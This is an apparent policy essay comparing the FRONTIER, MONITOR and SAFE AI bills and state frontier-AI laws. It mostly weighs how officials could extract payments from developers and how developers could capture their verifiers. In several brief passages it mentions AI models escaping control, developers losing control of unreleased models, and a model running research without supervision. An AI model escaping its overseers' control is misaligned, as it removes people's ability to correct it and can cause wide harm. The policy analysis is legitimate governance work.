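| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | July: the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders, an under secretary on most other matters | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary on blocking releases, the testing unit CAISI on the pace of development |
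| On what criteria | No binding federal standards. July: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | — | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the company |
| Must a release wait for approval? | No, but the government can block it | Yes | Testing comes first, and the Secretary can block release |
| Time limits | July: emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | — | — |
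| Appeal | July: a hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | — | — |
| Who pays the testers | July: the developer | — | — |
| Firms covered | July: developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026), it calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents it as six principles to guide laws and executive action. Because the plan is not a bill, it doesn't bind officials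 to deadlines or procedures. Continuous testing would catch dangers that appear after release, but each test would also give whoever ran it a new chance to make demands.

### What happens if officials say nothing

MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Officials could then extract payment just by delaying approval, so the most important clause in a bill like this is the one that specifies what happens when they are late.

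Under FRONTIER, a developer can release a model if the government does not act. The July version requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or at release, and the model can go on sale unless the Commerce Secretary orders otherwise.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how such an order works. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, normally with notice and a chance for the developer to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it expires after 90 days. Every order must include the reasons for it and the conditions that would end it. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

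A provisional order would cost our company about $320 million, and a final order would then cost it another $640 million. These are large threats, but the Secretary would have to send the order to Congress and might have to defend it before a judge. The company may therefore doubt that an official would go through with it just to get a favour. If it puts the chance at 10%, it should pay no more than $32 million to avoid a provisional order. Under an approval rule with no deadline, an official could cost the company $200 million by staying silent for four weeks, without having to give a reason.

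The company would also have little to gain by ignoring an order. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, or $70 million a week, while the model brings in $50 million a week. A company whose model earned $100 million a week could pay the fine for a single violation and still make money, but wilful violations are also crimes.

Under the July bill, any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. This partly addresses the worry that a developer could pass a new review and still receive an export directive. If the clause had been law in June, the government would have had to explain its objection to Fable, which it did not do in its letter to Anthropic.

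Officials could get around the clause by giving a different reason. An export official might cite the theft of technology by foreigners, and the Defense Department could still call a company a supply chain risk because of a dispute over contract terms. The clause also covers only restrictions, not requests like the one OpenAI received before limiting GPT-5.6. Such requests would carry more weight once companies knew that a legal order could follow.

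The grounds for an order are also fairly loose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by helping with weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", which an official could say of many models that are good at finding software flaws.

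The bill excludes information that people could get elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as sources. The exclusion would therefore not have covered Anthropic's best defence of Fable, which was that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. The rule makes some sense for safety, since a dangerous model is still dangerous when others like it exist. But it would let an official act against one developer and leave its competitors alone.

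According to Trahan's summary, each renewal of a final order requires a new finding, but the summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals. An official determined to keep a model off the market would have to justify the order again every 90 days. This is much better than an indefinite ban, but repeated renewals could still outlast the model's commercial life.

### A blocking power that starts before the standards

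Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The bill would therefore cover a danger that release rules miss, which is that a company could do harm with a model it never sells, for instance by letting it run the company's own research without supervision. But a developer would then need officials' cooperation much earlier and more often. Our company might wait once before using the model to help build its successor, and again before selling it.

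The timetable adds to the risk of extraction. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could halt a model for a year and a half before there was a standard to judge it by. Starting the emergency power early makes sense for safety, since AI is advancing too fast to wait 18 months. But an early power needs its own limits from the first day, such as the expiry dates and hearings in the July FRONTIER bill.

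SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues say that this power and the power to require human oversight would together in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other bills deals with this danger directly.

An official could also charge a great deal for a looser growth limit. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power for training, and CAISI lets one triple it each year while the other may only double it. After two years, the favoured company has 9 units for every 4 its rival has. Setting the same limit for everyone would leave an official much less to sell, but it would also make it harder for a challenger to overtake the leader. If companies proposed their own limits and CAISI only had to accept them, regulatory capture would be the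 larger danger.

Another part of SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This gives officials very little to sell, because victims would sue and a court would decide, so no official could waive the liability in return for a favour. But liability alone is too weak for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

Whichever bill passed, much would depend on who held the power. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary's office, although much of the bill depends on that office and many of the office's duties are discretionary. Under that line, the Commerce Secretary appoints the under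 secretary.

Most under secretaries need the Senate's confirmation, which gives senators a chance to question them about their ties to industry. An official whom the Secretary can appoint alone, and could probably dismiss, would find it hard to refuse if the Secretary wanted them to pressure a verifier. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licensing verifiers, but the under secretary could ignore their advice.

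The executive branch is also setting deadlines. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. No federal statute specifies the consequences for a company that misses the deadline, so they depend on what officials decide.

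### Rules that companies write for themselves

The parts of FRONTIER that give officials the least opportunity to extract rents are the most exposed to capture. In the July version, a large developer writes its own safety framework, including the level of risk it considers too high. Each year it hires an auditor to check that it has followed the framework. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, but the developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

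Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that makes an amateur 10% more likely to produce a dangerous toxin, and another sets its limit at 50%. Each then releases a model that raises the chance by 30%. Only the more cautious developer has broken its own rule, so only it faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. It can avoid a fine next time by raising its limit to 50% and publishing a justification within 30 days.

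The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which might prevent the weakest promises. These requirements would have to go through public consultation, so an official could not easily change them to suit one company. But the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. A fine of $1 million a day is also small for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day.

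For the very largest developers, the July bill adds private verifiers to check whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the chance of disaster is below 5%. One honest verifier might put that chance at 2% and another at 8%, so a developer would have good reason to hire the first.

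Among these very large developers, the test favours the one with the most customers. A less popular rival's model with the same dangers but only $5 billion in expected benefits would pass only if the chance of disaster was below 0.5%. The leading developer could therefore take ten times as much risk and still pass, and much of the evidence about benefits will probably come from its own forecasts.

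The verifier cannot block a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Separating testing from the power to decide helps against bribery. But a verifier that refers a client to the Secretary may lose that client's business.

To keep verifiers honest, the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. A verifier keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception is fair to careful verifiers, but it gives every verifier a reason to recommend many repairs, whether or not they matter. Because "safe enough" depends on weighing uncertain benefits against uncertain risks, an official could find grounds to threaten almost any verifier.

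The July bill defines more carefully which companies it covers. A developer enters the middle tier if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The under secretary may raise but not lower these thresholds and the computing threshold. Any change requires public consultation and takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

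An official therefore can't threaten to bring a growing company under the rules early. Offering a company a quick exemption would also be hard, because raising the threshold would take months and apply to everyone. But these limits on officials could considerably weaken safety. If better training methods made a model below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law. A start-up that had spent $8 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where developers must produce a transparency report but don't need a framework, audit or verifier.

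### Who should write the standard?

On 16 September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked the Senate for binding, government-set standards. They argue that companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also want compulsory independent audits, and want states to remain free to go further. SAFE comes closest to what they asked for. The revised FRONTIER meets their condition on state laws but not the one on standards.

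Supporters of the July version wanted something more flexible. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The evidence from car inspections gives some reason to doubt this feature of the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for focusing on the few companies at the frontier. Obernolte's stated aim was to protect the public "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

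Schiff (2026), by contrast, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. The senator also welcomes the biggest AI companies' requests for regulation. Stigler would have been more suspicious of these requests, but what matters is which regulation the companies ask for.

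In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered it much weaker than FRONTIER. The bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and Hashim thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

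The draft does not look like an attempt to keep out competitors, since weak rules would help them too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly expected industry to seek weak rules of this kind. But Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want limits on the government's power, because it had lost its best model for 18 days without learning what standard it had broken. In June it had supported a power to block unsafe models through a transparent process, but Hashim's account suggests that its draft mostly takes that power away rather than limiting how officials use it.

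The libertarian Cato Institute wants limits on the government for similar reasons. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. The treatment of Anthropic supports the claim that there are few clear limits. That is a reason to require deadlines, written reasons and appeals, which a bill with strict safety standards can include as easily as a bill with weak ones.

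Cato also wants federal law to override state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) says a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Whether to override state laws has been the most disputed point in the FRONTIER debate. FRONTIER's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years if they were specifically about AI model development, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

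The July version narrowed the ban to new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Bullock then called it the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The revised version, like MONITOR and SAFE, would leave stronger state laws in place. This may be one reason Trahan's revision has no Republican sponsor.

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) had been discussing a bill that would override state laws. They had not published a text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products to avoid catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who should run the tests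 and how much power the government should have. In October they appeared to be far from a deal.

Existing state laws on frontier AI do not give each state a veto over a release. If they did, overriding them would protect developers from demands that add up from state to state. Fifty vetoes would be far worse than the three permits in Shleifer and Vishny's example.

### What state officials could sell

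California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks.

California's bill, as its sponsor described it in a July 2025 State Senate release, would require large companies to disclose their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the governor's emergency office within 15 days, and they could not punish employees who reveal serious risks.

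Our company could release its model without waiting for approval from Sacramento. An official who wanted a payment could not offer a faster approval, and could only threaten to investigate or prosecute afterward, which is worth much less. If a late report could bring a $1 million fine, the company would have no reason to pay the official more than the fine plus its legal costs and the damage to its reputation.

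Letting several prosecutors enforce the same rules does more to prevent collusion than to prevent extortion. The July FRONTIER bill would let the federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in enforce its reporting rules. If a developer paid one of them for leniency, another could still sue, so a bribe would be worth less. But an honest developer might face threats from several of them, each wanting a settlement to announce.

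Incident reports can also give officials leverage over a company. If a developer confidentially reports that it lost control of a model for two days, an official knows something that could hurt the company's share price and might ask for a favour in return for silence. Publishing a short account of every incident after a fixed period would remove most of that leverage, but it could also discourage companies from reporting incidents that nobody would otherwise discover.

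Under these laws, the company that profits from a model decides whether to release it. A published safety framework may make the company more careful, because employees and customers can see when it breaks its commitments. If the company still releases the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, the state may get an incident report 15 days later, after anyone who wanted a copy has had time to download one.
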